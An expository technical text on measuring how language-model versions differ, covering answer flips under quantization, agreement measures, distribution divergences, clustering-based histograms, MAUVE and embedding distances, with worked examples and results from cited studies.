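In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six compression schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, which are now several generations old. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit originals, while flip rates reached 13.6%. Only the scheme that kept weights at 8 bits and intermediate calculations at 16 bits produced negligible flips. Harder tests tended to produce more flips. With two of the schemes, 12–30% of answers flipped on GSM8K's mathematics problems,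 compared with 2–4% on TriviaQA's trivia questions. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the totals on multiple-choice tests by 20–40%.

Gains nearly match losses, even though there are more ways for a right answer to become wrong than for a wrong one to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the "top margin", the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, and one 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones.

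Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur without compression, and that a drop of up to 2 points is often statistically significant rather than negligible. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measures how much the first objection matters. It tests two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), which choose one option from a fixed list. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions changed, including changes from one wrong option to another. An engine is the software that runs the model, and a kernel is a low-level routine that does part of the arithmetic.

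| What differed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the llama.cpp engine | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of the vLLM engine, depending on precision | 0–20 | 0–22 |
| Engine, at the original precision | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size (8 requests instead of 1) | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Compression to 4 bits clearly changed more decisions than noise did. The effect of 8-bit compression was harder to separate from noise, because the milder 8-bit format changed 21 of Clef-flash's decisions and restarting a 4-bit build changed 20. One repeat was also not enough to measure the noise, because three starts of the same 4-bit build of Clef, compared in pairs, differed by 4, 22 and 22 decisions.

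The effects of these sources of change are also not additive. One 8-bit build of Clef-flash differed from the original on 51 decisions when both ran on the same engine, and on 47 when the original ran on a different one. Changes in engine and precision can cancel on some items, so their effects can't be subtracted the way independent sampling noise can. Running both versions on the same engine and restarting each several times avoids most of the problem. The noise figures come from one machine and two models of one family, and Blagojevich and Sunderland warn that other hardware may behave differently.

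On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit build of Clef had nearly equal losses and gains, as in the 60-lost, 60-gained example. Of the 1,000 answers that changed, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy fell by 0.02 points. Changing only the engine altered about 155 decisions on the same questions.

### Correctness agreement from 8 bits to 2

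Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a measure called correctness agreement, which is the share of items that both versions get right. In the 1,000-item example it is 74%. It is related to the flip rate by

flip rate = baseline accuracy + new accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

which gives 0.80 + 0.80 − 1.48 = 0.12. They compressed four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters into eight formats, from 8 bits down to 2, and tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The highest agreement was 0.682, for Mistral 7B on the science questions of ARC, and Rababah and colleagues conclude that 31.8% of decisions flipped. But the remaining 31.8% includes questions that both versions got wrong, so the flip rate must be lower. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the same version of Mistral 7B had an agreement of 0.436 and, by the formula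 above, a flip rate of only 6.1%.

It is also unclear how much of the change comes from compression. For Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, the formula gives a flip rate of 6.3% at 8 bits and 7.5% at 2 bits, so most of the flips were already present at the mildest compression. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ARC fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, then stayed at about 64% down to 3 bits. In the Clef experiments, by contrast, compression to 8 bits lowered scores by at most 0.2 points. A difference in how the original and compressed models were run could explain a large change at 8 bits followed by little further change, so the Mistral and Llama results are weak evidence about the effect of lower precision.

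Flip rates are also hard to interpret when a model is close to guessing, because a high rate then mostly reflects the lack of any stable answer to preserve. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, Vicuna 7B scored 52% both before and after compression to 6 bits. The agreement between the two versions was 0.294, which implies that 45% of answers flipped. Two independent guessers with 52% accuracy would differ on 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. It was 0.106 here, compared with 0.877 for Mistral 7B on HellaSwag.

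### Next-token probabilities

Evaluators who can run both models themselves can also compare the probabilities each model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it chooses the next one. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) measured the total variation distance between these full sets of probabilities at the end of each prompt in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. Their 120 runs covered five models, four benchmarks and six levels of precision, including the original.

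The results for uniform 4-bit compression on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, show that this distance and the flip rate can diverge:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Flips | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken 7B | 68.9% | 68.7% | 4.84% | 0.560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | 77.2% | 4.08% | 0.215 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 76.9% | 4.08% | 0.030 |

Teuken's probabilities moved almost twenty times as far as Mistral's, yet its flip rate was similar and it lost less accuracy. One reason is that the distance is calculated from the probabilities of every possible next token after the prompt, whereas the answer depends on the probabilities of complete options. If probability moves from "Yes" to "yes", the distance grows but the answer stays the same. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping tokens into answers cannot increase the distance, and they caution that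 the distance does not measure correctness, safety or quality as users perceive it.

The distance is more informative when comparing two compressed copies of one model. For all three models, a format that keeps sensitive parts of the model at higher precision had a smaller distance and fewer flips than the uniform format. The distance can also reveal changes when no answers flip. Two small models answered "True" to every question on the reading test BoolQ, so at every precision they scored 62.2% and had no flips.

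The relationship is much closer when both measures concern the same choice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared the predictions of original and altered models at each position in the same text. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation distance, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The share of tokens that changed for a given KL divergence varied fourfold between models and texts. In comparisons across models and texts, the model with more changed tokens had the smaller KL divergence in 11% of cases and the smaller total variation distance in 1%.

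A small share of changed tokens can affect most long answers. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-8B model compressed to an average of 5.7 bits chose the same next token as the original at 98.1% of positions. In an answer of 364 tokens, that rate implies about seven different choices. When the model writes freely, each different choice also changes the text it continues from, so the two answers can diverge. Felicio did not measure how such changes build up.

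### Whether flips matter to users

Many flips may be harmless because the model was nearly indifferent. If compression lowers the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the most probable answer flips, but a user who receives randomly sampled answers would get "no" only two percentage points more often. But a fall from 95% to 55% produces no flip, even though the user would now get "no" 45% of the time instead of 5%. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) found a similar effect in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Compressing it to 4 bits shifted the gap between its "yes" and "no" scores more than compressing it to 8 bits did, though only 265 of 9,000 answers changed.

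There is strong evidence that compression mostly changes decisions on questions where the model was nearly indifferent between options. Clef-flash gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of questions. These questions account for every decision changed by the milder 8-bit format and 86–90% of those changed by 4-bit compression. Felicio also proves that a model's first choice can change only if the total variation distance between its original and compressed distributions is at least half the gap between its two highest token probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.90 and 0.05, the distance must be at least 0.425, so a changed answer where the model was confident indicates a large shift in the distribution.

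Such flips are rare. Of the 19,233 questions on which Clef was at least 90% confident, one 4-bit build changed its decision on 28 and another on 4. A flip between near-equal options can also matter to the person affected if the options lead to different actions, such as approving or rejecting a request. Any change may cause trouble for software that stores and reuses answers.

Dutta and colleagues tried to connect flips with quality using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks that GPT-4 graded out of ten. All six compressed versions of Llama 2 70B scored between 6.80 and 7.23, below the original's 7.43. But three of the six compressed versions of Llama 2 13B scored higher than their original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading. They also read the answers and found that compressed versions of the 70B model ignored instructions more often, for example by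 not starting a story with the required sentence. They call this reading subjective and say flips are "only a warning" of a difference that may or may not affect users.

The number of flips also gives little indication of how much harm they do. Felicio removed weights from Gemma 3 4B in two ways, matched for KL divergence on GSM8K and with nearly the same rate of changed tokens. One method reduced accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other increased it by 4.8. Evaluators should therefore report gains and losses separately and read a sample of the flipped answers, starting with those on which the baseline was most confident.

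## Sorting answers into clusters with vector quantization

Scores and right-or-wrong marks leave out most of an answer's content. To compare the answers themselves, an evaluator can sort them into groups and count each version's answers in each group. Some tasks supply the groups, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, but for free text an algorithm has to create them.

### Answers that fall into categories by themselves

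Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, ask a model the same question many times, each in a new session, and record how often it gives each answer. In one experiment they asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, to name the best music album ever. At a temperature of 0.8, it chose Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 answers and the Beatles' *Abbey Road* in the other 10%. They then told the model something about the user and asked again. The table shows some of the results at the same temperature, along with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, whose formula is below.

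| What the model knew about the user | Share naming *The Dark Side of the Moon* | Total variation distance from baseline | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 90% | – | – | – |
| Male | 92% | 0.02 | 0.001 | Preserved |
| Female | 100% | 0.10 | 0.052 | Reinforced |
| Spanish | 80% | 0.10 | 0.014 | Weakened |
| Nigerian | 80% | 0.20 | 0.152 | Weakened |
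| American | 36% | 0.54 | 0.245 | Displaced |
| Dislikes *The Dark Side of the Moon* | 0% | 0.90 | 0.769 | Displaced |

The labels describe what happens to the baseline's most common answer. If it remains the most common, the label is "reinforced", "preserved" or "weakened", depending on whether its share rises, stays about the same or falls. "Displaced" means that another answer has become the most common, and "competition" means that the top two have nearly equal shares. A change in share counts only if it exceeds 0.06, which is three answers out of 50. Even if the true share were 90% in both conditions, two samples of 50 would differ by more than that about a quarter of the time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the labels only for description, and an evaluator should not treat them as a test.

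The labels also depend only on the leading answer. The Spanish and Nigerian conditions are both labelled "weakened", and the leading answer has an 80% share in each. But the Spanish condition only moved some answers to *Abbey Road*, while in the Nigerian condition a fifth of the answers named albums that never appeared in the baseline, including one by the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. In the earlier example with four kinds of answer, the label would be "reinforced" because direct answers rose from 50% to 60%, even though refusals tripled.

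The framework also uses entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of answers, which is 4 if four answers are equally common. In the four-kinds example, this number falls only slightly, from 3.13 for the baseline to 3.02 for the new version, although one answer in five changed kind. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, so it would not change if direct answers and refusals swapped shares.

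Even these simple tasks need a rule for deciding which answers count as the same. The researchers told the model that the user loves music and asked for a 20-word reply with an explanation. At a temperature of 1.3, the 50 answers were all worded differently but named only five albums. Two such samples would probably have no exact text in common, so comparing exact texts would give a total variation distance of 1 even if both samples came from the same version.

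The result can also depend on the rule. In another experiment, the model had to classify a borrower whose debt payments took 40% of income, which the prompt defined as medium risk. Some replies began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. These replies count as wrong if the evaluator records the opening classification, but if the evaluator considers the whole text, every reply to one of the prompts is right. Garcia-Lorite and Merino grouped the answers by hand and recommend validating whatever rule an evaluator uses.

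Their experiments change the prompt and keep the model fixed, so they show how the measures behave but not whether the measures detect a model update. The calculation is the same when the prompt stays fixed and the model changes.

### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite and symmetric, unlike KL divergence, because it compares each version with an equal mixture of the two. If P and Q are the baseline and new distributions and M = ½(P + Q), then

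JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the four-kinds example, the shares are:

| Kind of answer | Baseline P | New version Q | Mixture M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Clarifying question | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

This gives KL(P‖M) = 0.0393 and KL(Q‖M) = 0.0437, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.042 nats. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which occurs when the versions have no answers in common. With base-2 logarithms, as in the table of albums, the divergence is 0.060 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. Papers and software use different units, so comparing published values requires checking which unit each one uses.

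Suppose someone tosses a coin to pick one of the two versions, then shows you one of its answers. You would need one bit of information to know which version wrote it, and the answer gives you 0.060 bits on average.

Two changes with the same total variation distance can have different Jensen-Shannon divergences. The four-kinds example and the Nigerian condition both have a total variation distance of 0.20, but their Jensen-Shannon divergences are 0.060 and 0.152 bits. In the four-kinds example, both versions give all four kinds of answer, so no single answer shows which version produced it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence gives more weight to answers that do, such as an album that appears in only one condition. It therefore suits an evaluator who worries about new kinds of behaviour, though total variation distance is easier to explain.

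### Turning free text into a histogram

Vector quantization creates groups for answers that have no obvious categories:

1. **Embed.** A language model turns each answer into an embedding, usually a list of several hundred numbers or more.
2. **Fit the codebook.** The k-means algorithm starts with k points, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until the assignments settle. The final points are the codebook.
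3. **Assign.** Each answer goes into the cell of the nearest point in the codebook.
4. **Count.** The share of a version's answers in each cell gives a histogram with k bars.
5. **Smooth.** The evaluator adds a small constant b to every count, so that a cell with c of the n answers gets the share (c + b)/(n + kb).
6. **Compare.** The two histograms go into the same formulas as any other set of shares.

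Without smoothing, a few answers can make the KL divergence infinite. Suppose that a cell contains none of the baseline's 5,000 answers and ten of the new version's 5,000. The KL divergence from the new version to the baseline is infinite, although those ten are 0.2% of the new version's answers. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) uses b = 1 with 500 cells and 5,000 texts from each source. With these settings, the two shares become 1/5,500 and 11/5,500, and the divergence is finite. But the 500 imaginary answers, one per cell, make up 9% of each histogram. They pull both histograms towards equal shares across cells, which makes the versions look slightly more alike. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite without smoothing.

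The result depends heavily on the embedding. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) compared how sensitive six ways of representing text were to known changes, such as a larger share of science posts in a collection of newsgroup messages. Word2Vec, which is based on individual words, generally did poorly. BERT, an early language model, and TF-IDF, which uses word frequencies, worked on some data and failed on others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models did well on all three datasets. Better embedding models have appeared since, but an evaluator can still run the same kind of test by mixing a known share of unusual answers into the baseline and checking that the distance rises.

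If both versions answer the same prompts and the cells sort answers by topic, each cell will contain nearly the same number of answers from each version, however differently the versions behave. One solution is to cluster the answers to each prompt separately, which requires many answers per prompt. Another is to subtract from each embedding the average embedding of all answers to the same prompt from both versions. The result reflects how an answer differs from other answers to that prompt.

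### Changes inside a cell

A histogram records only how many answers each cell contains. If the answers change but stay in the same cells, the histogram does not change.

The third version in the earlier example swaps the baseline's shares of hedged answers (30%) and clarifying questions (15%). Suppose that the codebook puts both kinds into one cell. That cell then holds 45% of the answers from either version, and every distance between the histograms is zero. Pimentel and colleagues write this loss as an identity:

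KL between texts = KL between cells + average KL within cells

For the third version, the KL divergence over the four kinds of answer is 0.30 ln 2 − 0.15 ln 2, or 0.104 nats. The part between cells is zero, so all 0.104 nats lie within the shared cell. The within-cell part is never negative, so the clustered divergence cannot exceed the true one. Apart from sampling error, a large distance between histograms therefore points to a real difference between the two sets of answers, but a small one may only mean that the cells are too coarse or sort the answers by the wrong features.

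More cells help only if the embedding separates the answers. A reply that recommends 5,000 mg of a drug instead of 500 mg may have almost the same embedding as the correct one, and the two would then share a cell at any practical k.

To find out which changes the cells capture, Pimentel and colleagues altered half of a set of 5,000 human-written web texts and measured the distance to the other half. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" had almost no effect. These ungrammatical texts scored closer to human writing on every cluster-based measure than the fluent output of GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models from 2019. Cutting each text to a third of its length had a larger effect. Shuffling the words, or removing all common function words, made the texts look completely different from the originals. Replacing the first half of each text with the first half of another also increased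 the distance, so the cells reflect coherence to some extent.

The researchers also tested whether a text's cell predicts its sentiment, topic or author. Cells fitted to general web text predicted the sentiment of reviews, at least when there were many cells. Cells predicted topic and author reasonably well only when the researchers fitted the codebook to texts that differed mainly in topic or author. An evaluator should therefore fit the codebook to answers from the model versions being compared instead of reusing one fitted to other text.

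### How MAUVE works

The best-known measure of this kind is MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), which compares a model's writing with human writing. It embeds samples of both, fits one codebook to the combined samples and counts each source's texts in each cell. It differs from the procedure above in how it compares the resulting histograms.

Pillutla and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can depart from human text. It may produce text that people would be unlikely to write, such as endless repetition, or it may be unable to produce text that people do write. In a comparison of two versions, the equivalents are additions (answers the new version gives that the baseline rarely did) and omissions (answers the baseline gave that the new version rarely does). KL(Q‖P) measures additions and KL(P‖Q) measures omissions, but either can be infinite.

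MAUVE therefore compares each histogram with a mixture, as the Jensen-Shannon divergence does, but uses every possible mixture instead of only the equal one:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, for λ between 0 and 1

Each λ gives one value for additions, KL(Q‖R), and one for omissions, KL(P‖R). These pairs form a curve called the divergence frontier. MAUVE converts each value d to exp(−c·d), where the constant c sets the scale, so a divergence of zero becomes 1 and a very large one becomes nearly 0. The score is the area under the converted curve. It is 1 for identical histograms and approaches 0 as they become more different.

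For the four-kinds example, with c = 5, some points on the curve are:

| Baseline's share of the mixture (λ) | Additions, KL(Q‖R) | Omissions, KL(P‖R) | Point on the converted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.183 | (1.00, 0.40) |
| 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.092 | (0.94, 0.63) |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | 0.039 | (0.80, 0.82) |
| 0.75 | 0.092 | 0.010 | (0.63, 0.95) |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0 | (0.44, 1.00) |

The two ends of the curve give the ordinary KL divergences between the versions, and the average of the two values at λ = 0.5 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The area under the curve is about 0.92. With c = 1 it would be above 0.99, so MAUVE scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same constant.

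The area does not show whether additions or omissions caused a low score. Swapping the two versions reflects the curve across its diagonal and leaves the area unchanged, so an evaluator has to look at the curve itself to separate the errors. Pillutla and colleagues tested Grover, a model that writes news articles, with ordinary sampling and with nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable next words. Nucleus sampling produced slightly less text that people would be unlikely to write, but it also missed more of what they do write.

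### The experiments of 2021 to 2023

Pillutla and colleagues ran the original experiments on GPT-2 and Grover, which are far behind current models. They gave the models the opening of a web page, news article or story and generated 5,000 continuations in each setting. As researchers expected, MAUVE scores generally put larger models closer to human text than smaller ones, and nucleus sampling closer than ordinary sampling.

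MAUVE also agreed with human judges, who compared pairs of continuations from eight systems (four sizes of GPT-2, each with two sampling methods) and chose which text was more human-like, interesting or sensible. *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening et al., 2026) reused these judgments with newly generated texts. In the worst case, MAUVE's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.86 for "human-like", 0.71 for "interesting" and 0.76 for "sensible". That is good agreement, but it comes from only eight systems, and the smallest was much weaker than the largest. Two successive versions of a modern assistant may differ far less, and in ways unrelated to how human the text sounds.

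*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a longer study by the same group, tested which parts of the method matter. Replacing KL divergence with related measures, or using a different summary of the frontier, gave perfectly correlated results. The embedding mattered much more. Most language-model embeddings worked, and so did the simpler GloVe word embeddings, but methods that compared strings directly did not follow the expected trends. The researchers also estimated the frontier using nearest neighbours or a classifier instead of a codebook. They recommend vector quantization as the default because these alternatives were slightly worse at identifying good settings for a model.

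The approach also works for images. In the same study, MAUVE correlated perfectly with the Fréchet distance, the usual measure for image generators. A newer measure, Codebook Histogram Distance, also uses a codebook to compare images.

### Whether the divergence or the clusters explain the results

The 2021 paper attributes MAUVE's success to the frontier, which captures the balance between additions and omissions, while older measures use only a single point. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the success comes from the clusters instead.

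They first tested whether the histogram closely approximates the distribution over texts, as the theory behind MAUVE assumes. For each GPT-2 model, they compared the true probability of a generated text with two estimates. One came from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, and the other from the share of texts in the same cell. The simple model's estimates correlated strongly with the true probabilities, but the cell shares correlated negatively with them for all four sizes of GPT-2. MAUVE is therefore not a close estimate of the divergence between the two distributions of texts.

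They then calculated five divergences, first with clusters and then with estimated text probabilities, and compared the results with the human judgments of the eight systems. Every divergence matched the human judgments better when calculated with clusters. With clusters, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and KL(Q‖P) did slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve. The measures also ranked all the altered human texts in the same order.

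This is fairly strong evidence for their view, and the 2023 study also found that the choice of divergence hardly mattered, while the embedding was crucial. Both studies used a few English-language systems from the GPT-2 family, so small differences between the divergences mean little. Someone comparing two versions can reasonably use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is simpler and has no scaling constant, and put the effort saved into choosing and checking the embedding.

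Pimentel and colleagues suggest two reasons why clusters help. First, a distribution over a few hundred clusters is much easier to estimate from 5,000 texts than a distribution over all possible texts, so the results vary less from sample to sample. Second, the clusters don't capture surface features such as articles, which good models nearly always get right. A developer could exploit this by producing text that scores well despite obvious faults. A more ordinary risk when comparing versions is that an update changes a feature the clusters don't capture.

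### Edits at the start of an answer

MAUVE's standard embedding is the last hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model computes internally when it reaches the final token. It can depend on the whole text, but in practice the end has more influence. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens near the beginning of texts with random ones, MAUVE did not detect the change, which reproduced a 2023 finding by other researchers. This is a problem for comparing assistants, because a refusal or an apology usually comes in the opening words.

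Averaging the hidden states over all positions, known as mean pooling, removes this problem but creates another. When Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless marker into texts at a rate of 10%, MAUVE was already close to zero and could not distinguish moderate from severe damage. Any measure based on histograms has this limit. Once two versions share almost no cells, moving their answers further apart does not change the score, because the histogram does not record the distances between cells.

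Kornhardt and colleagues propose a rival measure that doesn't use clusters, so they had a reason to look for MAUVE's failures, but their tests are easy to repeat. An evaluator can damage the openings of some baseline answers and check whether the distance to the undamaged ones rises. If it doesn't, the evaluator can try an embedding model that reads text in both directions, which may respond more evenly.

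### How many cells to use

With too few cells, different answers end up together and changes disappear. With too many, each cell contains only a handful of answers and the histograms differ by chance. Pillutla and colleagues express this in a limit on the average error for one summary of the frontier, when each version supplies n answers:

error ≤ √(k/n) + k/n + 1/k, apart from constants and logarithms

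The terms that contain n are the sampling error, which grows with the number of cells, k. The last term is the error from merging different answers, which shrinks as k increases. Setting √(k/n) equal to 1/k gives k = n^(1/3), which is about 17 for 5,000 answers. Many users of MAUVE instead follow the rule k = n/10, which gives 500.

The table shows the terms for 5,000 answers from each version. The last column is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence that two identical versions would show by chance, which is about (k − 1)/(4n) nats if all the answers are independent.

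| Cells | √(k/n) | k/n | 1/k | Sum | Divergence from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.120 | 0.001 nats |
| 100 | 0.141 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.171 | 0.005 nats |
| 500 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.418 | 0.025 nats |

With 500 cells, chance alone produces a divergence of 0.025 nats, more than half of the 0.042 nats in the four-kinds example. Collecting more answers does not reduce this if k stays at n/10, because the number of cells grows in proportion. With 50,000 answers and k = n^(1/3), or 37 cells, the chance divergence would fall to about 0.0002 nats.

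The figure of 17 is only a rough guide. The constants could change it considerably, and any k between about 15 and 40 gives nearly the same sum. The 1/k term also assumes a particularly good clustering of the answers, which k-means may not find. The conclusion that k should grow much more slowly than the number of answers is more reliable.

Experiments suggest that a small number of cells is enough to detect broad changes. Gupta and colleagues found that sensitivity levelled off between 6 and 10 cells on all three of their datasets, but they tested large shifts, such as collections in which 60% of the posts came from one category. With 10 cells, a new kind of answer that makes up 0.5% of the total would probably share a cell with more common answers. Gupta and colleagues advise using as many cells as possible while keeping enough answers in each to support a conclusion. An evaluator looking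 for smaller changes can run the comparison with several numbers of cells, such as 10, 30 and 100, and compare each result with the distance between two samples from the baseline.

Researchers disagree about whether MAUVE is sensitive to k. Pillutla and colleagues reported in 2021 that it can be highly robust to the choice of quantization. Kornhardt and colleagues held one model and dataset fixed and found that the score changed with both n and k. Under the usual rule of k = n/10, the score had still not settled at 5,000 samples. Both results can be true if changing k shifts all systems' scores similarly, which would preserve their ranking. That would reassure someone ranking several models with the same settings, but it is less reassuring for a team that uses a fixed alarm threshold or compares scores computed from different numbers of answers.

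### Refitting the codebook or freezing it

For every comparison, MAUVE fits a new codebook to the combined answers. Gupta and colleagues instead fit the codebook once, to baseline data, and reuse it. They assign each later text to the cell of the nearest point in that codebook, then use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the new histogram has moved from the baseline's.

A joint codebook is better at finding new kinds of answer than one frozen on the baseline. Suppose that 10% of the new version's answers are of a kind that the baseline never produced, and that they replace direct answers. With enough cells, a joint codebook may give them a cell of their own, which holds 0% of the baseline's answers and 10% of the new version's. A frozen codebook has no such cell, so each new answer is assigned to the cell with the nearest point. If that is always the cell for direct answers,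 the histogram stays the same. An evaluator can guard against this by also recording each answer's distance to its nearest point. If 1% of fresh baseline answers lie beyond a certain distance and 11% of the new version's do, the new version is producing something that the codebook does not cover.

A frozen codebook is better for tracking a service over time because its cells keep their meaning. If the codebook changes every week, cell 7 may contain refusals in March and recipes in April, and part of any change in the distance will come from the new cells. Daily monitoring also takes less computation with a frozen codebook, since only the new texts need processing. These advantages matter little for a single comparison between two versions, where a joint codebook is the safer choice.

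Gupta and colleagues describe a deployment on Fiddler, a commercial monitoring platform where most of them worked. The system tracked what users typed into the search bar of an online design service. Each day for two and a half months, it calculated the divergence of that day's queries from a baseline of 500,000, covering 1.3 million further queries in total. The divergence rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cell, which contained gibberish and queries in languages other than English. The cause was a change in how the service's data pipeline handled such queries. The frozen codebook worked well here because the baseline already had a cell for them. Because the system monitored users' queries, the case is only indirect evidence that the method would catch a change in a model's answers.

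For monitoring, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest comparing each new distribution with either the previous one or the original baseline. Comparing with the previous one shows when a sudden change happened, but it can miss gradual drift. If refusals rise from 5% to 15% by one percentage point a week, the total variation distance from one week to the next is only 0.01, which sampling error would easily hide. After ten weeks, the distance from the original baseline is 0.10.

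## Measuring distance between sets of texts without clusters

A histogram of clusters doesn't show how far apart the clusters are or how the answers differ within each one. Other methods skip the clustering and compare the embeddings directly. They take a set of embeddings x from the baseline version and a set y from the new version, and most return a number near zero when the two sets are alike.

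### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. It is the distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances:

F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½]

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per text, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. In the earlier example, the baseline always scored 7 and version B scored 4 or 10 equally often, so F² = 0 + 3² = 9 and the distance F is 3.

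The Fréchet distance misses any change that preserves the means and covariances. Suppose that on one coordinate, half of the baseline's answers are at −1 and half are at 1, while 10% of the new version's answers are at −3 and 90% are at ⅓. Both versions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance is zero even though a tenth of the new answers lie far from anything the baseline produced.

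Covariances are also hard to estimate, because the matrix for embeddings of 1,280 numbers has about 820,000 separate entries. Kornhardt and colleagues note that the image version of this distance is biased in small samples and usually needs large ones. Pillutla and colleagues tried a related method that treats embeddings as normally distributed, but had to reduce the number of dimensions drastically to use it.

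### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares every pair of texts. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the versions behave alike, two answers from different versions are as similar on average as two from the same version, and the terms cancel. A common kernel is the Gaussian, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2h²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. With unlimited data, MMD with this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

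With limited data, the bandwidth h determines which differences show up. If h is much larger than the typical distance between answers, all answers look alike, and if it is much smaller, each answer resembles only itself. A common default for h is the median distance between pairs of answers. The choice of kernel also affects which differences MMD can detect. If the kernel is cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two embeddings, MMD is the distance between the two sets' average embeddings after scaling each embedding to length 1, so it misses any change that preserves those averages.

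Energy distance uses distances instead of similarities and has no bandwidth to choose:

E = 2 × average ‖x − y‖ − average ‖x − x′‖ − average ‖y − y′‖

Take baseline scores of 4, 5 and 6 and new scores of 2, 5 and 8, which both average 5. The nine distances between the sets are:

| | New: 2 | New: 5 | New: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: 4** | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Baseline: 5** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Baseline: 6** | 4 | 1 | 2 |

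They add up to 20, so the average is 20/9. Within the baseline, the three pairs are 1, 1 and 2 apart. Counting each pair in both directions, and each score's distance of zero from itself, gives an average of 8/9. The pairs of new scores are 3, 3 and 6 apart, which gives 24/9. The energy distance is therefore

E = 2 × 20/9 − 8/9 − 24/9 = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

The energy distance reflects the wider spread even though the averages are equal. However, three scores from each version are too few to show a change. Even two samples of three from a single version with about this much variation would have an energy distance of roughly 1.8 on average. Leaving out each score's distance from itself removes this upward bias, and the corrected estimate here is −0.89. Some software reports the square root of E, so readers need to check which quantity was published before comparing values.

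If an evaluator has several answers per prompt, they can calculate either measure for each prompt and average the results, so that opposite changes on different prompts do not cancel out.

### A classifier that guesses the version

An evaluator can also train a classifier to predict which version wrote an answer. The evaluator trains it on answers to some prompts and tests it on answers to others, with equal numbers from each version. If the versions behave alike, the classifier should be right about half the time.

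The best accuracy a classifier can achieve is ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance. In the example with four kinds of answer, TV is 0.20, so the best classifier would be right 60% of the time. It would attribute hedged answers to the baseline, attribute direct answers and refusals to the new version, and guess at random for clarifying questions. A real classifier may do worse, so twice its accuracy minus one is a lower bound on the distance, apart from sampling error.

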